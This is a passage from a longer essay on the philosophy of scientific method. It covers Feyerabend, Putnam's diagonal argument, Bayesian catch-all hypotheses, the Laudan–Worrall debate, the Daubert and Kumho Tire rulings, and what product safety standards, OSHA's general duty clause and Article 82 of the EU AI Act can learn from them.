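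*Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019) summarises Paul Feyerabend's conclusion that scientists often violate all the commonly accepted rules, and that new theories succeed partly through propaganda, psychological tricks and jokes. He also thought that ad hoc hypotheses are often necessary until someone reaches a better understanding. Copernicus's assumption that the stars were very distant is a good example.

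Nola and Sankey say that Feyerabend meant "anything goes", the best-known phrase in *Against Method*, as a joke for his opponents, though many readers take it as his advice to scientists. If his opponents insisted on a rule that holds in every case throughout the history of science, this was the only one he could offer them. His own view was that scientists have many rules, each of which applies in some situations and has exceptions.

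Sankey answers those who think that Feyerabend abolished method by pointing out that a rule with exceptions is still a rule. A scientist may break one rule in some circumstances, but she may not break all of them at once, because it would be irrational to accept a theory that violates every criterion. She also needs a good reason for each exception.

Feyerabend's cases do not show how often breaking a rule helps. As an invented example, suppose that scientists have saved a theory with an ad hoc hypothesis 200 times and that 10 of these led to progress. Feyerabend would be right that the rule against such hypotheses has exceptions, but a scientist who knew nothing else about her case would be wrong to expect it to be one. History books make the exceptions look more common than they are because they include successes like Copernicus's and omit most of the 190 failures. But the ten successes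 may do more good than all the failures do harm. It could then be sensible for most scientists to follow the rule while a few break it.

Scientists can write exceptions into the rules, such as "unless the effect may be too small for present instruments", but only exceptions they have already met. Feyerabend's claim would then apply to the longer rule. His evidence is historical, so it cannot prove that every future rule will have exceptions, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says they have found a rule without any.

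### Putnam's diagonal argument

Rudolf Carnap was trying to define the degree to which any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if one correct definition existed, engineers could in principle build a machine that used it to always make the best possible prediction. He tried to prove that no such machine can exist. Sterkenburg (2018) sets out the proof in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

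The machine receives a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next symbol. Putnam required two things of it. First, if a computer program could generate the sequence, the machine should, from some point onwards, give the correct next symbol a probability above one half. Second, the machine's own predictions must be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

No machine meets both requirements. A simple predictor that uses past frequency illustrates why. After *n* symbols, of which *k* were 1s, it gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next is a 1. We can build a sequence that defeats it by computing this probability at each step, then writing 0 if it is more than one half and 1 otherwise.

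| Step | Sequence so far | Predictor's probability of a 1 | Symbol to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

The result is the sequence 101010..., which alternates forever. A child would spot the pattern, but the predictor never assigns the correct symbol a probability above one half.

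An engineer could repair this predictor by giving alternation some initial probability. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis "1, 0, 1, 0 and so on" and 1/2 to the old frequency rule. Its probability that the first symbol is a 1 is now 3/4, so the construction begins with 0. That refutes the alternating hypothesis, and the predictor falls back on frequencies. The new sequence begins 011010 and, after the first two symbols, repeats 1, 0 forever. The repaired predictor can learn the old sequence but not this new one, which is hardly more complicated.

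The same construction works against every computable predictor. A program can run the predictor and write down whichever symbol the predictor does not favour, so the sequence is also computable. It therefore follows a computable pattern that the predictor never learns. Logicians call this kind of proof diagonal, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence. Cantor built a sequence that differs from the first on the list in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on down the diagonal.

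Putnam gave the example of a sequence in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law if it were true, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well. Carnap objected that some computable patterns are not worth learning and that "no physicist would seriously consider" a law like that. He proposed considering only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. The alternating sequence meets this restriction, but more complicated predictors lead to sequences that may not.

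Putnam's proof shows that no single computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. It does not place any particular computable pattern beyond science, because each one has a predictor that gets it right, namely a program that generates that pattern. The proof also does not show how often a good predictor will fail in practice. We have no obvious reason to expect natural events to go against whatever a scientist predicts, so a method could miss infinitely many strange sequences and still serve us well.

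The proof also does not show that human scientists can do better than a machine. Putnam thought science escapes this limit because scientists keep proposing new theories. On his account, they accept the first proposed theory that fits all the data so far, and if somebody ever proposes the true one, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg points out that this works only because the proposals come from outside the method. If the way scientists come up with theories is computable, the method and its supply of theories together form a computable predictor, which the construction defeats. If it is not computable, it is hard to see how anyone could know that. Carnap's methods could also learn just as much if they had the same outside supply.

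In 1964, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff suggested a different way out, which was to combine the predictions of every possible computer program and give more weight to the shorter ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the combination learns every computable pattern, but that nobody can compute its predictions. A computer can only approximate them, and its user never knows how close the latest approximation is. Anyone who wants a prediction has to decide when to stop approximating, and if the stopping rule is computable, Putnam's construction applies again. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise concludes that computable approximations lose the guarantee of learning every pattern.

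### Bayesian updating as a fixed method

The best remaining candidate for a fixed method is Bayesian updating, a rule for changing degrees of belief in response to evidence. A scientist begins with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior. Each hypothesis also gives a probability to the evidence, called its likelihood. When the evidence arrives, she multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*:

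P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Here P(*E*) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses. Once the scientist has chosen the priors and likelihoods, the rest is arithmetic. Nola and Sankey describe a radical kind of Bayesian who thinks scientific method consists only of the laws of probability and this rule.

Duhem's problem is that logic alone cannot show which belief to blame when a prediction fails. Updating from prior probabilities can help. Suppose an astronomer in the 1840s is 90% sure of Newton's theory and, independently, 60% sure that there are no unknown planets. The astronomer then finds that Uranus is not where it was predicted to be. This would be impossible if both beliefs were true, and we can assume it is equally likely in the other three cases. Before the observation, the probability that both beliefs were true was 0.54, so the other three cases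 total 0.46. Newton's theory is true in 0.36 of that 0.46, so its probability falls only from 90% to 78%, while the probability that there are no unknown planets falls from 60% to 13%.

The disagreements Kuhn described also fit this picture, because two scientists can have different priors and still follow the same rule. Under fairly general conditions, enough evidence will bring them together as long as they agree about which hypotheses are possible, so they do not need to settle whose prior is better. If the true hypothesis is among those a scientist has considered, her predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1 as the data accumulate.

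One guarantee for Bayesian prediction does not even require any hypothesis to be true. Suppose a predictor receives a penalty of −log₂ *p* points whenever it gave probability *p* to what actually happened, so that a confident mistake adds many points and a certain, correct prediction adds none. Sterkenburg shows that if a Bayesian gives a hypothesis a prior of *w*, her total penalty will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than −log₂ *w* points, on any sequence. This is because her probability for the whole sequence is a weighted average that includes *w* times the hypothesis's own probability, so it cannot be lower than that. With a prior of 1 in 1,024, the difference is at most ten points, however long the sequence.

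These guarantees cover only the hypotheses she started with. A hypothesis outside her list has a prior of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for Salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. In a kitchen that takes proper precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and in one that does not, the chance is 20%. She orders five dishes, and all test positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion for the careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for the careless one. If she began with equal priors, she should now think the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one.

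But five positives out of five is surprising even for a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she had thought of this earlier and given it a prior of 1 in 1,000, with the rest divided equally between the two kitchens, its probability would now be about 86%. Because she had not thought of it, the rule leaves her almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

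She could have allowed for surprises by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else is going on", but its likelihood would be hard to determine. "The kitchen is careless" gives a definite probability to five positives, whereas "something else" includes contaminated strips, strips that never react, a rival who poisons the food and countless things that nobody can describe. Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior of 1% and splits the other 99% equally. If its likelihood is zero, the probability of the careless kitchen after five positives is almost 100%. If its likelihood is 1, that probability is about 1.6%. The phrase "something else" gives her no basis for choosing either likelihood or any value in between.

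*Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009) contends that no investigator ever has an exhaustive set of hypotheses. *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* adds that scientists in practice sum over only a limited range of hypotheses, so P(*E*), the probability of the evidence, becomes partly a matter of judgement. Ideally, a Bayesian would consider every possible explanation. *Thou shalt not take sides* observes that this ideal brings Bayesian reasoning surprisingly close to Feyerabend's view that all ideas are worth pursuing.

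Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, part of which *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints. George Barnard said that a hypothesis is useful only if people can use it to compute probabilities for the data, so it must be very well defined. Dennis Lindley called this a red herring. He said that a Bayesian's probabilities are conditional on there being nothing new, and that if someone comes along tomorrow with a brilliant new hypothesis, "of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett began to object that this would be inconsistent.

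Lindley's answer is good but incomplete. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) explains that adding a hypothesis leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. The inspector can therefore add the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated and still say that a careless kitchen is three million times as probable as a careful one. But to decide whether to close the restaurant, she needs to know how probable it is that the kitchen is careless. The ratio gives her that only if she assumes that one of the old hypotheses is true, and she doubts that assumption.

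### Open-minded Bayesianism

A Bayesian who introduces a new hypothesis has to choose its prior after seeing the evidence that suggested it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes a formula that fixes the prior in advance. If the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis is *K* bits long, its prior is 2 to the power −*K*. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe gets a prior of about one in a million, whether someone thinks of it before or after seeing the data. This penalises complicated hypotheses fitted to the data. But no general procedure can compute *K*, and it depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, the difference between two languages can be as large as you like. A Bayesian who uses the formula therefore still has to choose the prior, by choosing a language.

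Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a more modest approach, called open-minded Bayesianism. They keep the catch-all but give its prior and likelihood no numerical value. In their "vocal" version, these unknowns appear as symbols in every calculation. In the "silent" version, the scientist only makes statements that are conditional on the hypotheses she has so far. They also suggest a hybrid, in which she normally works silently and brings in the catch-all only when someone proposes a new hypothesis. The new hypothesis then takes its prior from the catch-all's share, and the ratios between the old hypotheses stay the same. If the inspector does this with her strips, the five positives count in favour of contamination, as they intuitively should.

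Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) prove in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that this openness weakens the guarantee of reaching the truth. They imagine a process that produces a 1 nine times out of ten. A scientist has already found the correct hypothesis, but people keep bringing her new ones, each of which predicts that the next symbol will certainly be a 0. If she gives each new hypothesis a probability of somewhat more than 10%, her probability of a 0 will keep returning to a value above the true 10%, so she never settles on the correct hypothesis.

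People can design a new hypothesis to fit the old data perfectly, so requiring small priors does not solve the problem. After ten observations of this process, a prior of just over 1 in 200 is enough to give such a hypothesis a probability of more than 10%. An endless supply of such hypotheses can therefore keep the scientist from settling on the truth, even if she gives each one a small prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the guarantee by limiting the priors and by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data as well as the scientist did. Only new data can then make it more probable relative to its rivals. This rule would make the inspector slower to suspect her strips. If she gives contamination a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the first five positives don't count in its favor. Each further positive multiplies its odds relative to the careless kitchen by five,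 so she would need five more infected dishes before contamination became the more probable explanation. It seems that a Bayesian has to choose between learning quickly from old evidence and protecting herself against an endless stream of hypotheses fitted to it.

The proof of failure requires an endless stream of new hypotheses. If they stop coming after the true one arrives, every version of open-minded Bayesianism reaches the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide admit that a real scientist would be unlikely to go on accepting new hypotheses indefinitely when the current ones fit well. But a rule for when to stop looking would have to be added to the method, and they do not supply one. The scientist may miss the truth by stopping too early, or be distracted by false hypotheses if she never stops.

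They also leave aside where new hypotheses come from, as Popper did when he denied that there is any method for discovering a theory. Not everyone agrees with him. Nola and Sankey mention the BACON programs, which researchers used to recover Kepler's third law of planetary motion from his data, so programs can evidently invent some hypotheses. But a program that invents hypotheses and then predicts from them is still a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction will produce a regular sequence that the program never learns.

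## Laudan and Worrall on changing the rules of method

Scientists revise their rules as well as their theories. Researchers now prefer double-blind drug trials to the ordinary ones they once accepted, and nearly everyone considers this an improvement. But if every rule is open to revision, it is hard to say by what standard the new rule is better. The philosophers Larry Laudan and John Worrall argued about this in print in 1988 and 1989. A safety committee faces much the same question whenever it revises its list of criteria.

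### How discoveries changed drug trials

A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *The Laws of Scientific Change*, describes hypothetical researchers who test a series of sleeping pills. They first give a pill to people with insomnia and ask whether they sleep better. When they learn that diet, stress and natural recovery also affect sleep, they add an untreated comparison group. Later they find that people improve just because they believe in a treatment, so they give the comparison group sugar pills and don't tell patients who has which. Finally, they discover that staff who know which pills are real give patients unintended cues, so they don't tell the staff either.

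Here is how one pill might fare under each rule, with 1,000 people in each group (the numbers are made up):

| Type of trial | What researchers had just learned | Sleep better with the pill | Sleep better in the comparison group | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | | 600 | No such group | 600 |
| Controlled | Many people recover anyway | 600 | 350 | 250 |
| Blind | Belief in a pill helps people sleep | 600 | 500 | 100 |
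| Double-blind | Staff give away which pills are real | 540 | 510 | 30 |

A difference of 30 could easily be chance, so a pill that looked excellent under the first rule may not work at all.

According to eCampusOntario, scientists adopt a method only if it follows logically from theories and other methods they already accept. The chapter concedes that most historians and philosophers of science doubt that any such general law exists, but the sleeping pill example fits it well. The discovery that belief helps people sleep justifies giving out sugar pills only if researchers already hold that a trial should separate the effect of the drug from everything else. Laudan and Worrall disagree about whether a rule like that has to stay fixed.

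### Laudan's three levels

Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, explains that Laudan was reacting to a hierarchical picture of science, in which scientists who disagree about facts appeal to the rules of method they share, and scientists who disagree about rules ask which rule better serves their shared aims. If they disagree about aims, they have nothing further to appeal to.

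Laudan's *Science and Values* (1984) replaces the hierarchy with a network in which theories, methods and aims can each correct the others. Blind trials are his example of a factual discovery that corrects a method. A theory can do the same. In the eighteenth century, many physicists distrusted theories about things that nobody could observe. The wave theory of light depended on an invisible ether, and Laudan argued that the success of such theories led physicists to accept a method that allowed them. (Critics have replied that this episode involved no radical change of method.)

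Aims are open to correction too. As Freedman describes Laudan's view, it is rational to abandon an aim on discovering that nobody can achieve it. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), Laudan applies this to truth. He argues that scientists could not recognise a true theory if they had one and cannot tell whether they are getting closer to one, so it is irrational for them to aim at true theories. He thought they should aim to solve problems instead.

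The same paper lists rules that had changed over the centuries, including those for handling experimental error and for deciding how much credit to give a theory for a surprising prediction. Many philosophers resisted this history because they thought objectivity required a permanent set of methods, without which each scientist could choose whatever method made his own theory look good. Laudan replied that a permanent method might be sufficient for objectivity but is not necessary. Scientists can judge rival theories by the best method available at the time, just as they accept the best available explanation and expect to replace it one day.

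### Worrall's objection

Worrall reviewed *Science and Values* in 1988 and wrote that Laudan's model "sounds just the ticket" but is "a ticket onto the rocks". His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. A change of method is an improvement only if the new method does better than the old one by some standard.
2. If that standard can itself change, the new method is better only relative to the standard we happen to accept now.
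3. On Laudan's model, every standard can change.
4. So, on Laudan's model, a change of method is never an improvement except relative to our present standards.

Worrall calls this conclusion relativism, and an example shows why it is unwelcome. A doctor in 1900 might have thought that the best judge of a treatment is an experienced physician who knows the patient. She might have seen a double-blind trial as a step backwards, because physicians need to know which treatment each patient is getting and the trial hides it from them. A modern researcher would disagree with her. If each is right by their own standard, and there is no other standard, neither has made a mistake.

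As Sankey notes, Laudan claimed only that some central rules have changed and that none is immune to change in principle. One might therefore answer Worrall that scientists change one rule at a time and judge each change by the rules they keep. But after fifty such changes, none of the original rules may be left, and a scientist who worked under them might reject the new ones, even though each change looked sensible to the people who made it.

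Worrall's own account of drug trials avoids this difficulty. He held that one principle stayed fixed throughout, namely that scientists should test a theory against plausible rival explanations of the evidence. When they discovered that belief can help people sleep, they gained a new rival explanation, and they applied the old principle to it by using sugar pills. The doctor in 1900 already accepted this principle. She would not have credited a sleeping pill with helping a patient whose noisy neighbours had moved out the same week. Once she learned how strongly belief affects sleep, she would have had reason, by her own standards, to want a blind trial.

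This explains very well why the change was an improvement rather than a fashion. However, the fixed principle gives researchers little guidance, because it doesn't specify which rivals are plausible. A researcher who knew nothing about belief or unintended cues could follow it faithfully and still accept a bad trial. The rule may well change again. *The Elastic Ruler* points out that trials use patients' response to a placebo as the zero point for measuring a drug, and compares this to measuring with a ruler that stretches. If 400 people improve on sugar pills in one hospital and 510 in another, and 540 improve on the drug in each, the drug will look far better in the first. Worrall's principle would still hold whatever rule researchers adopt in response, partly because it is so general.

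### Rules with a track record

Laudan rejected the second premise in his 1989 reply, *If It Ain't Broke, Don't Fix It*. He argued that a method needs a justification, and that never having changed does not provide one. Astrologers, for example, have used much the same methods for centuries, and this does not justify those methods. He called "scientists have always worked in the same way" a "laughably feeble" answer to a relativist. If we can show that one method is better than another, it doesn't matter that scientists three hundred years ago used neither.

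To show this, Laudan treats a rule of method as advice about how to reach a goal, a position he calls normative naturalism. Popper's ban on ad hoc hypotheses becomes "if you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". Such advice assumes that following the rule tends to achieve the goal, and people can check that assumption against experience. They also have to check the alternatives, since a rule is good advice only if it works better than the other rules available.

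Laudan had earlier tried to judge methods by whether they fitted historical episodes that seemed obviously rational. *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* (Sankey, 2020) documents how he gave this up. That seems wise, because our sense of which episodes were rational probably comes from the methods we already use.

Medical researchers have since tested the well-established rule about blinding in much the way Laudan recommends. Schulz and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias*, compared 250 trials and found that those without double-blinding exaggerated the odds of benefit by about 17% on average. Moustgaard and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials*, compared more than 1,100 trials and found no clear average difference between blinded and unblinded trials. They still advised researchers to keep blinding as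 a safeguard until others had confirmed the result. We can work out by reasoning alone that blinding removes differences in what the two groups believe, but we need evidence to learn how much those differences matter, and so far that evidence is mixed.

### Where the justification stops

Worrall answered in *Fix It and Be Damned*, also published in 1989. He argued that if every rule needs a justification, so does whatever justifies it, and the demand never ends. He thought that people must eventually stop arguing and simply assert some basic principles of rationality. If that amounts to relativism, he wrote, "then relativism wins", but he denied that this was the serious threat. He worried more about someone who rejects current scientific standards and says that science may adopt his own tomorrow. Worrall saw no good answer to such a person unless some principles are fixed.

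Trials without blinding may also be smaller or less carefully run, so their results might differ for reasons other than blinding. Schulz and Moustgaard therefore compared trials of similar treatments and allowed for other differences between them. This follows Worrall's principle of testing a claim against rival explanations.

Laudan had anticipated the regress. He proposed to stop it with a general principle: if one method has consistently served an aim and its rivals have not, we should assume that it will serve the aim better than they will in future. He thought that rival schools of philosophy all accept this principle, so they can use it to settle disputes about other rules. Sankey points out that a sceptic can still ask what justifies the principle. Laudan's answer was that if it is unsound, no general rule is sound. This answer does not prove that the past is a guide to the future,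 but nobody can learn from experience without assuming that it is.

Sankey concludes that Laudan's position can be defended against the charge of relativism, because a rule's record can justify preferring it to another even if neither is permanent. The endless demand for justification is a serious threat, but Sankey thinks a naturalist can refuse it, because scientists don't demand an ultimate justification before they accept a result. He adds that Laudan's general principle is open to revision too, since it depends on induction continuing to work.

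It is hard to see how anyone would revise it, though. They would need evidence that past success had stopped predicting future success, and using that evidence would itself rely on past success. In practice Laudan seems to have a fixed standard too, and his disagreement with Worrall is narrower than the titles of their papers suggest.

The dispute depends on the second premise, that a standard which can change supports only a relative judgement. As Worrall states it, this premise seems too strong. Researchers who compare blind and ordinary trials need a standard that both sides accept and that stays fixed during the comparison, even if it may be revised later. But a weaker version of the premise is still true: nobody can show that a new method is an improvement if the only evidence is that it does well by its own rules.

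Laudan's account of aims is more vulnerable. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, argues that the model needs a theory of which aims are legitimate, and uses creationists as a counterexample. Their aim of defending scripture may be achievable, and their methods may have an excellent record of achieving it. Freedman, who has defended Laudan against other critics, argues that Laudan escapes relativism only if at least one constraint on aims stays fixed.

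### Daubert v. Merrell Dow

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court had to say what counts as scientific knowledge. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies involving over 130,000 patients, and none found that the drug caused malformations in humans. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data.

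The lower courts excluded the families' experts under a rule from 1923, which admitted a scientific technique only if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. This was in effect a closed list with one item. It excluded new methods, even sound ones, and admitted unsound methods that were generally accepted.

The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, adopted in 1975, had replaced the old test. The Rules allowed an expert to testify to "scientific knowledge" that would help the jury. In an opinion that cites Popper, the Court suggested that judges ask whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what the technique's error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. The Court declined to set out "a definitive checklist or test" and told judges to be flexible.

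Laudan would recognise these factors as means to an end. Courts can add or drop a factor as they learn how well it identifies reliable evidence. General acceptance, for example, was once the whole test and became one factor among several. But the judge's aim stays the same throughout a case, so an expert who fails on all the factors can't answer that he has a different idea of what evidence is for. That fixed aim is enough to satisfy Worrall within a trial, even though lawmakers could change it afterwards by amending the rule.

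Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that the 1923 test was obsolete but objected to the general advice. He said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that some other judges wouldn't either. He also feared that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges added a factor of their own. They asked whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit or had formed their opinions in order to testify. None of the families' experts had studied the effect of Bendectin on limb defects before the litigation, and the court excluded their evidence again in 1995.

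### Kumho Tire and the judges

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the same approach applied to engineers. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the family's expert blamed a defect. He used his own list of four signs that a driver had overloaded or underinflated a tyre. If he found fewer than two, and nothing else, such as a puncture, explained the failure, he concluded that the tyre was defective. This tyre showed some of each sign and had badly repaired punctures, but he judged the signs too slight to count.

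The trial judge excluded the expert after applying the *Daubert* factors. Asked to reconsider, he agreed that he should treat them flexibly but still excluded the expert. The Supreme Court upheld his decision. It said that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, and that the *Daubert* factors may or may not help, depending on the subject. It also said that an expert should show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in ordinary professional work.

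If that were the only standard, it would be relativist, because each profession would set its own. The Court avoided this by observing that general acceptance proves nothing when the discipline itself is unreliable, as with astrology. So the factors vary by field, as Laudan would expect, but following a field's own rules isn't enough to establish that the field is reliable.

Studies of what judges did with this freedom are not very encouraging. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. Most supported the role that *Daubert* gave them, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, so Rehnquist's suspicion was evidently well founded. About the same proportion understood error rates, while far more understood peer review and general acceptance. *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony in State and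 Federal Criminal Cases* (Groscup et al., 2002) examined 693 appeal decisions and found no overall change in how often courts admitted experts.

The ruling had more effect on civil cases. Dixon and Gill (2001), in *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases Since the Daubert Decision*, analysed 399 federal opinions. The share of challenged evidence that judges found unreliable rose until about 1997 and then fell. They think the fall may reflect lawyers adapting to the new standard. Lawyers may have begun to hire better experts, or the same experts may have learned to describe their work in terms of the four factors, and it is hard to tell from the court records which happened.

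Judges also seem to have been lenient with familiar kinds of evidence. The National Research Council reported in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) that DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link a sample to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Courts had kept admitting bite-mark and hair comparisons for years after *Daubert*. The factors were adequate here, since questions about testing and error rates would have exposed the weakness, but judges did not press them. A 2023 amendment to the rules made explicit that whoever offers an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. The drafting committee said that many courts had wrongly left such questions to the jury.

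### What safety standards can borrow

As in science and *Daubert*, people can keep the general aim of a safety standard fixed and revise its criteria as they learn more. The heater committee wants to prevent intolerable harm in homes. The five-second switch-off and the 8 mm rod are means to that aim, and each should be kept only if it serves it. If heaters that pass the tilt test cause no fewer fires than heaters that fail it, the committee has a reason to replace the test. Cars with good small-overlap ratings have lower death rates, which is evidence in favour of that criterion.

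Discoveries can also change a safety criterion, just as they changed drug trials. The aim was still to protect volunteers, but once researchers learned that certain monkey immune cells lack the receptor that TGN1412 acts on, finding no harm in monkeys became much weaker evidence that such drugs were safe.

Worrall's objection applies to any standard that defines its own success. Suppose a law defines a heater as safe if it meets the current edition of the list. If the committee then deletes the tilt test, heaters that failed only that test become safe by definition, and nobody can use that definition to show that the new edition is worse. The committee needs to state the aim separately from the criteria and judge both editions by something outside them, such as the number of burns and fires.

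The comparison fails because heater makers respond to the rules. Adopting double-blind trials doesn't change a sleeping pill's chemistry, but adopting a forward tilt test may lead makers to change to the cheaper switches that sense only forward falls. Following Laudan's principle, the committee would have relied on the test's past success, but that success came from a market where nobody had a reason to design heaters just to pass it.

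Laudan could reply that the committee should instead have used the record of similar tests after they became binding, when makers could save money by designing products to pass them. This is good advice, but such records are scarcer, and the committee may have to wait for injuries before it has one for its own test.

Scientists have reasons to evade rules too. A drug company has much to gain from a favourable trial, and researchers sometimes measure many outcomes and report only the flattering ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before it begins, which makes selective reporting easier to detect. The contrast between scientists and manufacturers is therefore one of degree. But a scientist with a poor argument usually has to persuade rivals who want to refute it and can keep trying for decades. A heater maker has to satisfy one laboratory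 once, and the people who would be harmed by a mistake take no part in the assessment.

Makers also need advance notice of what a binding standard requires. Researchers can decide today that they no longer trust an unblinded trial from 1950, and nobody has much cause to complain. A maker who has built 40,000 heaters to the published list has more cause if an inspector then applies a new criterion. This makes safety criteria harder to revise than scientific ones. It also gives makers a reason to lobby over each revision, and some of them will present a weaker test as a lesson from experience.

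The appeals court's extra factor in *Daubert* suggests a partial remedy. The judges gave more weight to research that experts had done before they had a reason to reach a particular answer. A heater committee could likewise ask for warranty claims and repair records from before it announced a test, when makers kept them for their own purposes and had no test to design for.

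## General duties, goals and safety cases

The heater committee can revise its list every January, but an unlisted danger can still hurt people between revisions. Lawmakers and regulators have two main ways to deal with such dangers. They can add a residual clause to the list, or set a goal and make the developer argue that the product meets it.

### The general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces detailed rules for American workplaces, on everything from ladders to lead dust. The 1970 law behind those rules also contains a general duty clause. As Safety News Alert's *OSHA General Duty Clause* quotes it, every employer must provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. In an advisory letter, OSHA (2003) lists what it has to prove:

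- The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard that its employees faced.
- The hazard was a recognized one.
- It was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- A feasible and useful way to correct it existed.

Suppose a hotel uses the wireless heater in its laundry room. A manager turns it on by phone from the front desk, not knowing that a towel has slid onto it, and the towel catches fire and burns a cleaner. The injury is serious, and a cheap wire guard would have kept the towel off, but it would be hard to show that the hazard was recognized.

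OSHA can do this by showing that the employer knew of the hazard, that the employer's industry knew, or that common sense would have revealed it, though the National Law Review notes that the common-sense route is only for flagrant or obvious cases. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*, company memos and near-miss reports can prove what an employer knew, and voluntary industry standards can help prove what an industry knew. OSHA would have a good case if someone had recorded a towel scorching in the same laundry a month earlier, but it might have none if this was the first such fire anywhere.

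Whether a hazard counts as recognized depends on how broadly OSHA describes it. Every hotel knows that cloth on a heater can burn, but far fewer have thought about a heater that comes on when nobody is in the room. If the description is broad enough, almost any new danger is an example of an old one, but such a description gives the employer little idea what to do about it.

The OSHRC, the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations, has rejected a citation because the government had not proved that the hazard was recognized. A judge made that ruling after an accident at a company called Penrod, and most of the commissioners agreed with him. One dissented, arguing that the judge's analysis conflicted with earlier decisions.

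The general duty clause works much better when somebody already knows of a danger that no standard covers. In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed its trainer, Dawn Brancheau. OSHA had no standard for whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the clause. A federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, partly because SeaWorld's own precautions with that whale showed that its managers knew of the danger.

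Requiring recognition is fair to employers, since a citation usually brings a fine and it seems wrong to fine people for missing what nobody could have known. But it also gives them a reason not to look for hazards, because a manager who writes a memo about a possible danger creates the evidence OSHA would need to prove recognition.

Specific rules can also displace the general duty clause. According to OSHA (1979), an employer who complies with a specific standard counts as meeting the general duty for the hazards that standard covers. If a workplace rule required the 8 mm rod test for grilles, and a worker with thin fingers burned one on the element, the employer could cite the rule as a defence. A federal appeals court narrowed this defence in 1987, ruling that an employer who knows a standard is inadequate may still be in breach of the general duty. The clause therefore gives little protection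 when everyone shares the false assumption behind a standard.

### Article 82 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a residual clause that applies regardless of what anyone knew. Under Article 82, if a national authority finds that a high-risk AI system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company responsible to remove the risk. The company has to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. The European Commission rules on whether the national decision was justified.

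For example, a company might sell software that ranks job applicants and meets every requirement. A university might then discover that it marks down people who mention caring for a sick relative. The authority could order a correction even if nobody had suspected such a problem.

Doing without the recognition requirement is easier to justify here, because under Article 82 the company counts as having complied and has to fix the system, but isn't penalised for an offence. That partly answers the complaint that makers cannot tell from a list what will pass. They know that following the rules won't make them lawbreakers, though they still can't be sure of being allowed to keep selling the product unchanged.

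Article 82 helps only if somebody notices the risk, probably after the system is already in use, and like the general duty clause, it does not itself require anyone to search for new dangers. It also covers only high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely by listing uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. If a new danger appears in a use that nobody thought to list, authorities have to rely on other powers.

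### Goals and safety cases

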